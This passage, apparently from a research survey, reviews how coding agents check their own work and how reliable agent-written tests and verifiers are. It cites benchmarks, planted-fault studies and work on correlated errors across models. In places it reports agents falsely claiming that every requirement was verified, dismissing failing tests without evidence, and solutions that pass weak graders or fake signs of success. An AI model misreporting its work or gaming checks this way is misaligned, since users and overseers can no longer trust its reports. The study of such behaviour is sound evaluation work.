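| Check | Right overall | Right after a pass | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check, Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 30% | 3.1 |
| First check, GPT-5.5 | 49% | 64% | 1.8 |
| Last self-test after a failed stage, FeatureArc | 22.6% | 24.5% | 1.1 |
| Last self-test after a passed stage, FeatureArc | 70.2% | 71.3% | 1.05 |
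| Test run before submission, BOBA | 91.4% | 91.7% | 1.04 |

Tests can improve an agent's work even when the final pass is uninformative, as in the bottom rows. An agent that finds an error normally fixes it and tests again until the tests pass, so the errors left at the end are mostly ones its tests can't find. Suppose an agent's tests catch nine of its ten errors and it fixes all nine. The work is much better, but the last test run would pass whether or not the tenth error was there, so an observer learns nothing from that pass about whether the error remains. The first-check figures therefore better indicate how much checks help the agent, while the last-check figures are more relevant to someone deciding whether to believe its report.

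Agents often report that everything has passed, even when they have failed the task. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 that Kimi K3 had failed in a scaffold called openJiuwen. Of these failures, 35 ended with a final report, and in all 35 the agent said it had verified every requirement.

### Failures that agents explain away

A failing self-test at the end of a stage is weak evidence partly because agents choose when to stop. In FeatureArc, 367 stages ended on a failing self-test, and in 321 of them the agent said that the failure was unrelated to its work or older than its changes. An agent can easily check this by running the same test on the code as it was before the stage, but agents did so in only 23 of the 321 cases. They mostly had no evidence for their explanations, though many may have been correct, since 45% of stages with a failing last test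 passed the hidden tests.

Agents sometimes dismiss a failure that turns out to be real. Cuadron and Gupta looked at 300 failed requests from an earlier version of their experiment. In at least 43, a test named in the agent's own output later failed in the hidden grader, and the agent's last mention of that test still showed it failing. In three of the 35 Terminal-Bench 4 failures with final reports, the agent had also seen a discrepancy but blamed it on something other than its own work, such as a fault in its test setup.

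These cases need a different remedy than missed errors do. The check worked, but the agent misread the result, so a better check would not have helped.

Among the failures where the checks did pass, the tests were usually too narrow. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) examined 249 wrong submissions from agents that could run and revise their code for finite element analysis, a standard way to calculate how structures bend and vibrate. In 73% the tests covered too little, and in 70% the agent relied on general consistency checks, which many wrong programs also satisfy. In 28.5% the tests contained the same error as the code. These categories overlap. Because the sample includes only failures, it can't show how often code that passes its checks is correct, but it suggests that the problem extends to scientific programming.

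### How far to trust the rates

A program assigns the grade in Luo's method, but the judges decide where the candidate begins and what the check found. On 20 trajectories with human-corrected labels, the three judges were individually right 77% to 87% of the time. Luo and colleagues used the majority verdict, which is probably more accurate than a single judge's, but a sample of 20 leaves a wide margin of error. If the judges mark a candidate too early, the grader fails unfinished work, and a harmless early check looks like a missed error. FeatureArc's labels are better supported. One of its authors labelled 180 stages without seeing the judges' answers and agreed with them on the last test result in 163 of the 179 comparable cases.

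A larger limitation is that Luo and colleagues count only the first round of checks. Judging roughly from the published rates, the first round finds about 25 errors in 100 GPT-5.5 candidates, and the agent repairs 19 of them. But the number of right solutions rises by 29 between the first candidate and the end. So at least ten of the 26 or so errors that the first round missed seem to have disappeared later, either because the agent checked again or because it had not really finished. The same calculation for Qwen3.5-9B suggests that few or no missed errors disappeared later. The stronger models may therefore be better at checking, compared with the small one, than their first-round detection rates suggest.

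The first round can also involve very little checking. Under the judges' instructions, listing a directory to see whether a file exists counts as a check, and finding the file counts as a pass. Compiling a proof for the first time also counts, although many programmers would regard that as part of writing it. The 61% detection rate includes both kinds of check alongside serious tests.

All ten models ran in one scaffold, Harbor's *Terminus-2*, which gives the model a single terminal and never asks a user for help. Its base prompt doesn't tell the model to test its work, so the 99.5% checking rate isn't simply the result of following an instruction. However, the judges' instructions mention "confirmation prompts", which suggests that the scaffold asks the agent to confirm before it finishes, and this could trigger some checks. Checking rates could differ in another scaffold, as the rates of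 test runs did between Claude Code and PI.DEV.

Finally, the hidden grader can be wrong. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, describes a Django issue about flushing, which means sending waiting text to the screen at once. The agent had to fix a bug that made a program's call to flush have no effect. A Qwen model instead added a flush after every write, and the explicit call still did nothing. The official test writes some text, calls flush, writes again, and then checks whether any flush has happened. The test passed because the writes had triggered a flush. The patch also crashed on outputs that can write but not flush, which had previously worked. Luo's method would count a candidate like this as correct.

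Benchmark builders do find and fix such faults. For TerminalBench 2.1, the maintainers changed 26 tasks from version 2.0 to correct bugs, adjust time and resource limits, or make the grader harder to cheat. Wang and colleagues looked for the opposite fault, hidden tests that demand something the agent couldn't have known. They sampled 60 stages in which the agent's tests had addressed every requirement and passed, but the hidden tests failed. The specifications stated the expected behaviour outright in 34 stages and implied it in 12. In the other 14, it followed from the existing code. Unfair tests therefore can't explain much of the gap in FeatureArc.

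### What a measure of the disposition should add

None of these rates is a good measure of an agent's disposition to check its claims. A checking rate of 99.5% is too close to 100% to show much difference between models, and the detection rate also depends on how well a model writes tests and what kinds of mistakes it makes.

Neither the task nor the scaffold should mention tests, edge cases or confirmation. The count should also require more than just any evidence. One option is to list the claims in the agent's final message and count a claim as checked only if the agent, after its last relevant edit, ran something that would have come out differently if the claim were false. The shop agent's test on 2, 4 and 6 wouldn't count as a check on the claim that the crash is gone.

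**Planted defects.** Giving every model the same hidden fault keeps differences in detection from depending on whose mistakes are more obvious. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) plants faults in the results that agents get from their tools. Once per task, at or after the halfway point, a tool returns a value with the right type and shape but the wrong content. Either a number is off by 20% to 60% or a list is missing an item. The underlying data stay intact, so an agent that looks again can find the correct value.

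Agents do poorly when the data they receive is faulty. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agents on 120 cases each, and all five did worst on the 40 with stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. The best agent handled 29 of these and the weakest 13. In one case, the agents were asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census. Three gave the old figure as current, while two noticed the year.

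Tests that use planted faults need controls. An agent that raises the alarm every time would detect every fault, so each task needs a clean copy to count false alarms on. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) pairs clean and corrupted runs, and calculates behaviour rates only from runs where the log shows that the agent received the corrupted data. *CatchBench* (2026) accepts a planted fault only if it matches a documented kind of failure, has no trivial giveaway, and leaves the faulty runs statistically similar to clean ones.

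These faults are in data that the agent receives, though, and an agent may be more or less disposed to check its own work. Luo's replay technique could help test this more directly. A researcher could restore an agent's session to its first candidate, change one line of the code, and let the agent continue. The agent might notice the edit because the file no longer matches what it wrote, so the researcher would have to distinguish that from finding the fault by testing.

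**Checks that take effort.** Running a one-second test is weak evidence that an agent will work to find out whether its claim is true. A check that takes twenty minutes, or uses up a limited budget, is stronger evidence. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) let agents inspect the sources of only two stored memories before making a decision. Agents traced an important constraint to its source in about one episode in five when a memory presented it as settled, and in about seven in ten when that statement was removed. When the constraint was out of date, agents still followed it in about three decisions in four.

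Some checks aren't worth making. Ignoring false alarms, a check is worth making if *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than the resources it uses, where *p* is the chance that the work is wrong, *d* the chance that the check would reveal the error, and *L* the loss from an error that gets through. If the work is wrong one time in ten, the check catches half of errors, and the shop's owner loses two hours to each error that gets through, then the check is worth up to six minutes of the owner's time. If the work is wrong half the time, the check is worth up to thirty. A good measure would vary the resources a check uses and the loss from an error, test whether the agent's checking changes accordingly, and give low scores to agents that always check or never check.

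Self-checking is best measured on tasks that look like real work, because an agent that recognises a test may check more or less carefully than it would for a customer. Du's experiment with Claude Code gives some reason for concern, since sessions ran longer when the prompt said that nobody would review the code. Public benchmark tasks are easy to recognise, especially for a model trained on them. Tasks from private records of ordinary use would be better, and a researcher could ask models to distinguish these tasks from real requests, then keep only the ones the models can't identify.

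This requirement conflicts with the need for planted faults, because a run of tasks that all contain a strange fault doesn't look like ordinary work. The faults would have to be rare. If one task in twenty contained a fault, giving each model a hundred chances to catch one would take two thousand tasks.

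## How good are the checks that agents write?

An agent that always checks its work still needs checks that can tell right work from wrong. Researchers test these checks on solutions they already know to be right or wrong.

They need many such solutions, because one passing example shows very little about a check. Suppose the shop's owner asks an agent for a check that can judge anybody's repair of the averaging function. The agent writes its own repair, which prints 0.00 on days without sales, then writes a check that expects 0.00 and confirms that the repair passes. The repair would also pass a check that accepts every program, or one that accepts only programs identical to the repair.

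A good check accepts every valid solution and rejects every invalid one. Writing such a check can be harder than solving the task, because a solver needs only one solution that works, while the check's author has to know which features of that solution the task requires and which are free choices.

### Judging any solution to a task

In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write checks for 222 tasks from six existing benchmarks. In 95 tasks, the solution is a set of calls to software tools, such as the calls that cancel five restaurant bookings. In 80, a solver must put an environment into the right state, for example by exchanging an item in a customer's order. The other 47 are bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified. The agent gets the same instructions and environment as a solver, and writes a program that returns "pass" or "fail" for any proposed solution. It can test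 the program on its own solutions, but its score depends on 4,993 hidden cases.

Of these cases, 1,566 are right. They include one reference solution per task, 840 solutions that differ from it only in presentation, and 504 that solve the task in another way. The wrong cases include unfinished solutions, near misses and 798 attacks, such as solutions that fake a sign of success. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks and dropped 45 because the original benchmark's grader was faulty. They dropped all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, 35 of them because the grader counted skipped tests as passes.

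The score is the percentage of correct solutions that the check accepts, plus the percentage of wrong solutions that it rejects, minus 100. A perfect check scores 100. A check that always gives the same answer scores 0, and a coin toss scores 0 on average. All 19 models used the same scaffold, Pi. The table shows eight of them.

| Model | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | Score |
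|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 52.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.6% | 85.1% | 46.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.4% | 83.3% | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 35.2% | 87.1% | 22.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 |

All 19 models wrote checks that were better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones. Depending on the model, the checks accepted 21% to 70% of right solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of wrong ones. Crashes explain only part of this, because most of the right solutions that each model's checks didn't accept got an explicit "fail". Each model wrote only one check per task, so small gaps in the ranking, such as the one between Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, may be due to chance.

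How often the models' checks accepted right solutions depended heavily on the kind of task. The average was 79% on tool calls, 40% on bug fixes and 28% on tasks about the state of an environment, where no model reached 50%. On tool calls, eight of the 19 models were better at accepting right solutions than at rejecting wrong ones. Average rejection of wrong solutions was between 85% and 91% on all three kinds of task. Acceptance was probably higher on tool calls than on bug fixes because a tool-call check mostly compares function names and arguments, whereas programmers can fix a bug in many places and many ways.

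A check that rejects every attack isn't necessarily useful, because it may also reject correct solutions. On the environment tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's checks accepted none of the attacks, but they also accepted only 23% of the correct solutions. On the bug fixes, 17 of the 19 models wrote checks that accepted no attacks, yet those models' scores ranged from −26 to 77.

### Checks that reject everything

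A check that rejects every solution catches all the wrong ones but also falsely rejects all the correct ones. In the records of nine models, Yin and colleagues found that such checks produced 88% to 96% of each model's false rejections.

The same pattern appeared in a separate batch of checks by GPT-6 Astra. In one run of all 222 tasks, 75 checks (about a third) rejected every solution, right or wrong, and these accounted for 551 of the 587 false rejections. The published rates imply that the other 147 checks accepted about 97% of right solutions and rejected about 92% of wrong ones, so they worked well and, if anything, erred towards leniency.

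A check that rejects everything is easy to catch by running it on one solution known to be correct. But the agent may not have one, since finding a correct solution is often the task.

Tests for small Python functions divide in much the same way. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to write tests for 164 programming exercises from the written description alone, with reasoning turned off. GPT-5.1's tests accepted 36% of correct solutions and Claude Opus 4.8's accepted 44%. Among the smaller open-weight models, between 5% and 39% of tests, depending on the model, accepted the exercise's standard solution. The tests that did so rejected about 5% or less of the other correct solutions.

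Chen and colleagues examined the failures of one of these models, Qwen2.5-14B. Of its 164 test suites, 115 ran normally but rejected the standard solution because an assertion was wrong. When Chen and colleagues replaced each wrong expected value with the value that the standard solution returns, the share of usable suites rose from 21% to 69%, and these suites still caught about 95% of wrong solutions. The model had therefore chosen good inputs but worked out the wrong answers for them, which is another example of the oracle problem. The suites that remained unusable all required the function to raise an error on inputs the description never mentions.

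The 5% figure makes the tests look somewhat better than they are. The correct solutions in that experiment came from Qwen models, and when Chen and colleagues used solutions from other model families, the false rejection rate of Qwen2.5-14B's usable suites rose from 1% to about 6%. A test can accept the standard solution and still depend on habits that its author shares with the people or models who wrote the solutions.

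### Self-tests that share the mistake

Surprisingly many agents in VerifierBench submitted a check that accepts nothing, even though they could try out their checks first. Yin and colleagues read the code and trajectories behind 16 faulty checks by GPT-6 Astra. They picked these cases to explain failures, so the 16 can't show how common each cause is. Each check imposed a condition that the task did not. One check had to recognise a shopping order with three office items. Its keyword list included "headset" but not "headphones", so it counted only two office items and rejected all nine correct solutions.

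In eight of the 16 cases, the agent tried its check only on solutions that already met the mistaken condition. Yin and colleagues call this *confirmatory self-testing*. Their clearest example is a Django bug that made some nested database queries refer to the wrong data model. It went as follows:

1. The agent wrote a check that rejected any patch to a file named `conftest.py`, `sitecustomize.py` or `__init__.py`. Tampering with files like these can change how tests run, so the rule looks like a precaution against cheating.
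2. To try the check out, the agent wrote a patch that it believed was right. This patch edited a file called `query.py`.
3. The first attempts failed for technical reasons, such as a badly formatted patch. The agent fixed these one after another.
4. The check then passed the agent's patch and failed both a wrong patch and an empty one, which is exactly the result that a careful tester hopes for.
5. The four right patches among the hidden cases all edited an ordinary Django source file that happens to be named `__init__.py`. The check rejected all four without running any of their code.

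To expose the mistake, the agent needed to try to trace each condition in its check back to the task, then test the check on a valid solution that broke any condition it couldn't trace. Here, that solution would have been a patch to a file named `__init__.py`. More patches to `query.py` would not have exposed the mistake. Wrong patches would not have either, because a check can reject a wrong patch for a bad reason and still appear to work.

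Running in Claude Code, GPT-6 Astra also wrote a check for this bug. That version protected the test files but allowed changes to Django's own code, and accepted all four right patches and rejected all ten wrong ones. Its self-tests were no better than before, though, because they also edited only `query.py`. The four right patches are variants of one repair, so the example shows one mistake rather than four.

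In the other eight cases, no solution that the agent believed to be right passed its check. In one, a task about a bank customer's credit card, the check's list of allowed tools left out a permitted query that looks up the customer's past disputes. The agent tested the check only once with a solution it believed to be right, and that test failed because the agent had used up its allowance of runs in the environment. It submitted the check anyway, and the check rejected all nine right solutions. All eight agents acknowledged in their final messages that they had not finished validating their checks, so a user who read those messages would have had good reason not to rely on the checks.

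### Scaffolds and reasoning effort

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 66.2 in Claude Code, 12.2 points more than in Pi and the best result among the 36 combinations of model and scaffold that Yin and colleagues tried. But developers' own scaffolds did not always help. Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 15.0 points in Google's Gemini CLI, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 9.2. All four GPT models did worse in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, losing between 4.1 points (GPT-6 Astra) and 26.6 points (GPT-5.6 Sol).

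Some of these differences result from a single line in a check. In the restaurant task, the check that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in Codex required the raw text of the calls to be in JSON, a common data format, although this wasn't in the instructions, so it rejected all seven correct solutions. The check that the same model wrote in Pi read the calls in the structured form provided and accepted all seven. Both checks rejected all 20 wrong solutions.

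In an online-shopping task, whether the check worked depended on whether the agent had seen a correct result. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 carried out the requested exchange and wrote a check that compared solutions with the resulting state of the order. This check accepted all nine correct solutions. In Pi, the agent's shell commands failed, so it wrote down the steps of an exchange it had never managed to run, and the resulting check accepted none of the correct solutions.

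These comparisons don't isolate the scaffold's effect, because the reasoning settings also differed. Opus 4.8 ran in Claude Code at high effort with thinking on, but thinking was off in the Pi runs whose records list a setting.

A cleaner experiment varied only the reasoning effort of GPT-6 Astra. Raising it from low to high hardly changed the score, which rose 0.5 points in Pi and fell 1.3 in Claude Code. Scores on bug fixes rose slightly in both scaffolds, but scores on environment tasks fell.

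The limit on runs may explain some of this. Agents could run code in the environment 20 times per task, and runs for exploring the task and for testing the check both counted. In Pi, the low-effort agent exceeded the limit on 4 of the 127 tasks that had one, and the high-effort agent exceeded it on 77. On 30 of the 32 customer-service tasks, the high-effort agent hit the limit before writing the first version of its check. More effort might help an agent that sets aside some runs for testing, but Yin and colleagues did not try this.

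Turning reasoning on may matter more than increasing it. Chen and colleagues compared tests written with and without reasoning on 80 of the Python exercises. With reasoning, the share of correct solutions that the tests accepted rose from 49% to 79% for Claude Opus 4.8. For GPT-5.1, it fell from 39% to 32%, and the overall quality of the tests did not clearly change.

### Tests for real attempts at bug fixes

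Benchmarks for bug-fix tests have often checked only whether a test fails on the old code and passes on the reference repair. *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder standard, using a collection of 82,579 candidate patches from coding agents' attempts at 619 tasks in ten programming languages. According to the official tests, 27,749 of the patches are right and 54,830 are wrong, so the tests an agent writes for a task are run on an average of about 45 right patches and 89 wrong ones.

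The correct patches are the important addition because they help show when a test is too strict. An earlier benchmark, SWE-Mutation, has 800 tasks and 2,636 faulty programs by Lu and colleagues' count, but no correct patches besides the reference repairs. It can reveal that a test misses faults, but it detects an overly strict test only if the test rejects the reference repair.

An agent's tests meet all three of Lu and colleagues' criteria on a task if they fail before the reference change and pass after it, accept every correct patch, and reject every incorrect one.

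| Model | Reference change reproduced | Right patches accepted | Wrong patches rejected | All three criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 50.2% | 88.6% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 62.2% | 83.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 66.8% | 85.9% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 40.6% | 80.2% | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0% | 49.4% | 82.5% | 4.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 38.8% | 53.6% | 85.4% | 3.7% |

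GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced the reference change on 59.29% of tasks but met all three criteria on only 9.21% (57 of 619). Its lead over the two Claude models in the table could be due to chance. The last column is a harsh measure because one wrong verdict among a hundred or more patches fails the task. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected every wrong patch on 48% of tasks and accepted every correct patch on 29%.

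These tests were again mostly better at rejecting wrong patches than at accepting right ones. Claude Opus 4.8 was an exception, accepting 76% of right patches and rejecting 74% of wrong ones. It still met all three criteria on only 5.5% of tasks, so balancing the two kinds of error is not enough to make a test reliable.

A test can fail on the old code and pass on the reference repair, yet still accept wrong patches and reject right ones. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote such a test for a bug in Caddy, a web server. Caddy's `default_bind` setting tells the server which network addresses to use, and the server failed to start if the setting listed more than one. The test ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so it accepted a patch labelled wrong. It also required an error message when the setting was empty, so it rejected a patch labelled right. Across all patches for this bug,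 the test rejected 66% of the wrong ones and accepted 49% of the right ones.

The issue mentions neither the order of the addresses nor an empty setting. The agent invented the requirement about the empty setting, much as Qwen2.5-14B invented requirements in the Python exercises. But it's hard to blame the agent for leaving out the order, since the description gave no hint of it. Some of the errors in these results are therefore mismatches with the official tests on behaviour that nobody specified.

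The official tests can also be too weak. *SWE-ABS*, which strengthened the tests of a popular bug-fixing benchmark, found that about one in five AI solutions that had passed the original tests was wrong. If the same were true of the patches labelled right in Lu and colleagues' study, some of the rejections counted as mistakes would be correct. But wrong labels could not explain most of the strictness. Even if a fifth of the patches labelled right were wrong, and GPT-5.6 Sol's tests had rejected all of them, those tests would still have accepted only about 63% of the patches that were truly right. The share of wrong labels is also probably below a fifth, because Lu and colleagues removed tasks whose official tests looked weak or too closely tied to one implementation.

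They also removed tasks on which a panel of agents consistently reproduced the reference change. The remaining tasks are harder than average, so agents' tests for routine bugs are probably better than these figures suggest.

### Too strict on other solutions, too lenient on the agent's own

Luo and colleagues found that the checks agents write for their own first candidates seldom fail correct work but often pass incorrect work. This leniency seems odd, because the checks agents write for others' work tend to be too strict.

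Both errors can occur because the author of a check has one particular solution in mind. In the shop, the agent assumed that a day without sales should show 0.00, and it built this assumption into both its repair and its check. If the owner wants a blank instead, the same check passes the agent's incorrect repair and fails another programmer's correct repair, which leaves a blank.

People make this mistake as well. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing tasks for agents, describes graders "built backwards from one answer rather than derived from the instruction". Such graders reject valid solutions that take a different approach. The guide recommends that task writers keep running agents on the task, see what they try, and change the grader whenever it rejects a valid approach.

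The Django check fits this explanation, since it passed its author's own patch and failed every correct patch that edited a different file. The tool-call results also fit. Those tasks leave little room for different solutions, so a check that fits one correct solution should fit most of the others, and the models' checks accepted correct solutions most often on these tasks.

The explanation is still an inference, because Luo and colleagues studied different tasks and mostly different models, and they counted even very light checks. An agent in VerifierBench has to write a complete program, and each condition in that program could reject a valid solution. A direct test would run each agent's check on its own solution and on other agents' solutions to the same task, with enough right and wrong solutions in each group to compare the error rates.

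Whether a check more often passes wrong work or fails correct work affects which of its results a user should believe. The table shows how much each result multiplies the odds that the work is right, calculated from the published rates and counting undecided results as failures.

| Check | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's first check on its own work | × 1.8 | × 0.16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's tests on other agents' patches | × 4.4 | × 0.56 |
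| GPT-6 Astra's checks for any solution | × 12 | × 0.34 |

If the work is as likely to be right as wrong, a pass from one of GPT-6 Astra's checks raises the odds that it is right to about 12 to 1, while a failure lowers them only to about 1 to 3. When GPT-5.5 checks its own work, a pass barely changes the odds, but a failure lowers them to about 1 to 6. The two models had different tasks, so the table can't show which one writes better checks.

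These factors are also averages over checks that vary widely in quality. In the run where a third of GPT-6 Astra's checks rejected everything, a failure from one of those was no evidence of an error, while a failure from one of the others was strong evidence. When a check fails and the agent can't tell which kind it is, the agent should run it on a solution it has separate reason to believe is right, to see whether the check can pass anything, before changing its code.

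## What makes a check independent of the work it judges?

More tests from the agent in the shop would probably have missed the crash too, because the misreading behind its repair also shaped its tests. A simple model illustrates the problem, with made-up numbers. Suppose that a share *s* of the errors in an agent's work come from misreadings that its tests inherit, so that no test catches them. Each test catches any other error with probability *d*, and one test's misses are unrelated to the next one's. Then *n* tests miss this share of all errors:

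*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)^*n*

Suppose every test misses the same 30% of errors (*s* = 0.3), and each test independently catches 80% of the rest (*d* = 0.8). One test then misses 44% of all errors, two miss 33% and three miss 31%. Adding more tests can't bring the miss rate below 30%. If the agent halves *s* to 0.15, two tests miss only 18%.

Real errors don't divide this neatly, because a test can inherit part of a misreading and some errors are much harder to catch than others. But an agent that already has a few tests will usually gain more from a check with different blind spots than from another test of the same kind.

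### Where independence can come from

Each method in the table removes some shared errors and leaves others.

| Method | Shared errors it removes | Shared errors it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Write the check before the solution | Expected values and inputs chosen to suit the code | The author's misreading of the task |
| Write it in a separate context | Assumptions from earlier in the trajectory | Misreadings that the model tends to repeat |
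| Freeze it | Later edits that make the check fit the code | Any mistake already in the check |
| Use another model | Habits peculiar to one model | Mistakes that most models make |
| Use facts from outside | Wrong guesses about the right answer | Errors in the facts, and cases they don't cover |
| Use a proof checker | Faulty reasoning and forgotten inputs | A wrong formal statement |

The order in which a model writes code and tests matters because a language model bases each new word on all the text before it, so faulty code can influence the tests that follow. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this effect with five models and three sets of Python exercises. They collected solutions that gave wrong answers, kept at most one per exercise, and preferred faults that few of the official tests expose. Tests that models wrote after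 the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, while tests written without it detected 25%. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the difference. Even the tests written without the faulty code missed three-quarters of these faults, so hiding the code is far from enough when the task itself makes a mistake likely.

Running the check in a separate context makes it more independent, because the new session has none of the first agent's reasoning. But the new session needs the task as well as the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer with no outside specification can only compare the code with itself. Tao and colleagues, who use a separate test agent, note that separating the contexts doesn't make the errors statistically independent, since both agents can misread the same issue in the same way.

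Freezing a check prevents an agent from changing it to make flawed work pass. Otherwise, an agent whose function crashes on an empty list could edit the test to expect the crash instead of fixing the function. Freezing doesn't correct a test that was wrong from the start.

Outside facts reduce the need to guess. The shop's owner could say that last Sunday had no sales and that the summary should have shown a blank. That settles the most important case but doesn't cover a day with only refunds. The till records cover many more days, but an agent that counts refunds as sales in its function may do the same when it recalculates from the records. A reference implementation can give an answer for almost any input, but where the task leaves the choice open, a test may treat the reference's arbitrary choice as a requirement.

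A proof checker removes nearly all doubt about the reasoning, so the main remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't say what was intended. One safeguard is to have a model write the statement twice and use a solver to check whether the two versions are equivalent. This works only if wrong versions tend to differ from each other. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), two wrong statements in the same formal language were equivalent in 25.2% of pairs on a set of Python exercises. Using two different formal languages reduced this only to 21.9%. On a set of programming-contest problems, the rate fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. Using a second language therefore helps a little, but much of the misreading happens before the model starts writing in either one.

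### Programs that failed together

Engineers hoped for independent errors long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, several people write the same program separately, and the system takes the majority answer. Some engineers also proposed testing on huge numbers of inputs without an oracle, counting an output as correct whenever two programs agreed on it. Both methods rely on separate authors rarely making the same mistake.

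Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program without discussing it. The program reads simulated radar data, evaluates 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each student's program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

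Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, and more than one student forgot the 180° case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson attribute these mistakes to gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis rather than to an unclear specification. All the shared faults they had analysed involved programs from both universities.

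Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment used a casual development process, weak testing and a small classroom problem. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, written about five years later, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, at least where the critics had published failure rates. They also pointed out that the critics had counted identical faults without testing statistically whether failures coincided, even though different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA-led study with 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, had meanwhile reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson's experiment.

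The reply also warns that if programmers tend to make a certain mistake, the people who construct the test data may well make it too. However, Knight and Leveson rejected independence only for one small program, and they did not claim that using several versions is useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They tried 69 combinations of scaffold, model and programming language, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the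 programming language often made no difference, as 81 of the 146 pairs of imperfect programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a majority vote of three failed 131 times. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst trio failed 419 times. A vote corrects a mistake that only one program makes, but not one that two of the three share.

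### How different are different models?

The agents in that experiment all worked from one specification. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs generated by twelve models, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to DeepSeek v3.2, for 224 contest problems in five programming languages. On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict. On edge cases, where a second opinion is most useful, the figure was 71.8%.

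A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. Asking a model for an unconventional solution barely changed which inputs it failed on. Programs fail on the same inputs partly because some inputs are harder for all of them, but a user who relies on agreement between programs is misled whatever the cause.

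Models also share mistakes outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On another set, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer errors but share more of the ones they make.

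On legal questions, overlapping errors can make a majority vote less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting gave no way to identify which one. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasting errors from three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

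Those studies compare answers. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied how 37 models judge answers on nine benchmarks, mostly of mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. They measured how much more often an answer was right if the judge had accepted it. The improvement was smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged answers from another model family. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept their own wrong answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports a similar bias on questions about medical images, where every model accepted its own wrong answers more readily than other models', even though nobody told it whose answer it was judging.

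A different model should be a better judge than the one that did the work, other things being equal, but other things often differ. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work. A strong model from another developer did not review the work significantly better than a fresh session of the original model. The two models found partly different errors, and one review from each caught 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. But two reviews by the other developer's model were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so that model's skill may explain the gain just as well as its difference from the original.

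In the model of shared errors, switching to another model can lower both *s* and *d*. If *s* falls from 0.3 to 0.2 and *d* from 0.8 to 0.6, a single test misses 52% of errors instead of 44%.

### Separating the builder from the verifier

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, combine several of these methods into a procedure for releasing software that agents have written. One agent builds the program, another verifies it, and a person decides whether to release it. Five rules govern them:

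- The builder's own tests never count as sufficient evidence.
- The builder doesn't see the verifier's tests. It learns only which input failed, what happened and which requirement this broke.
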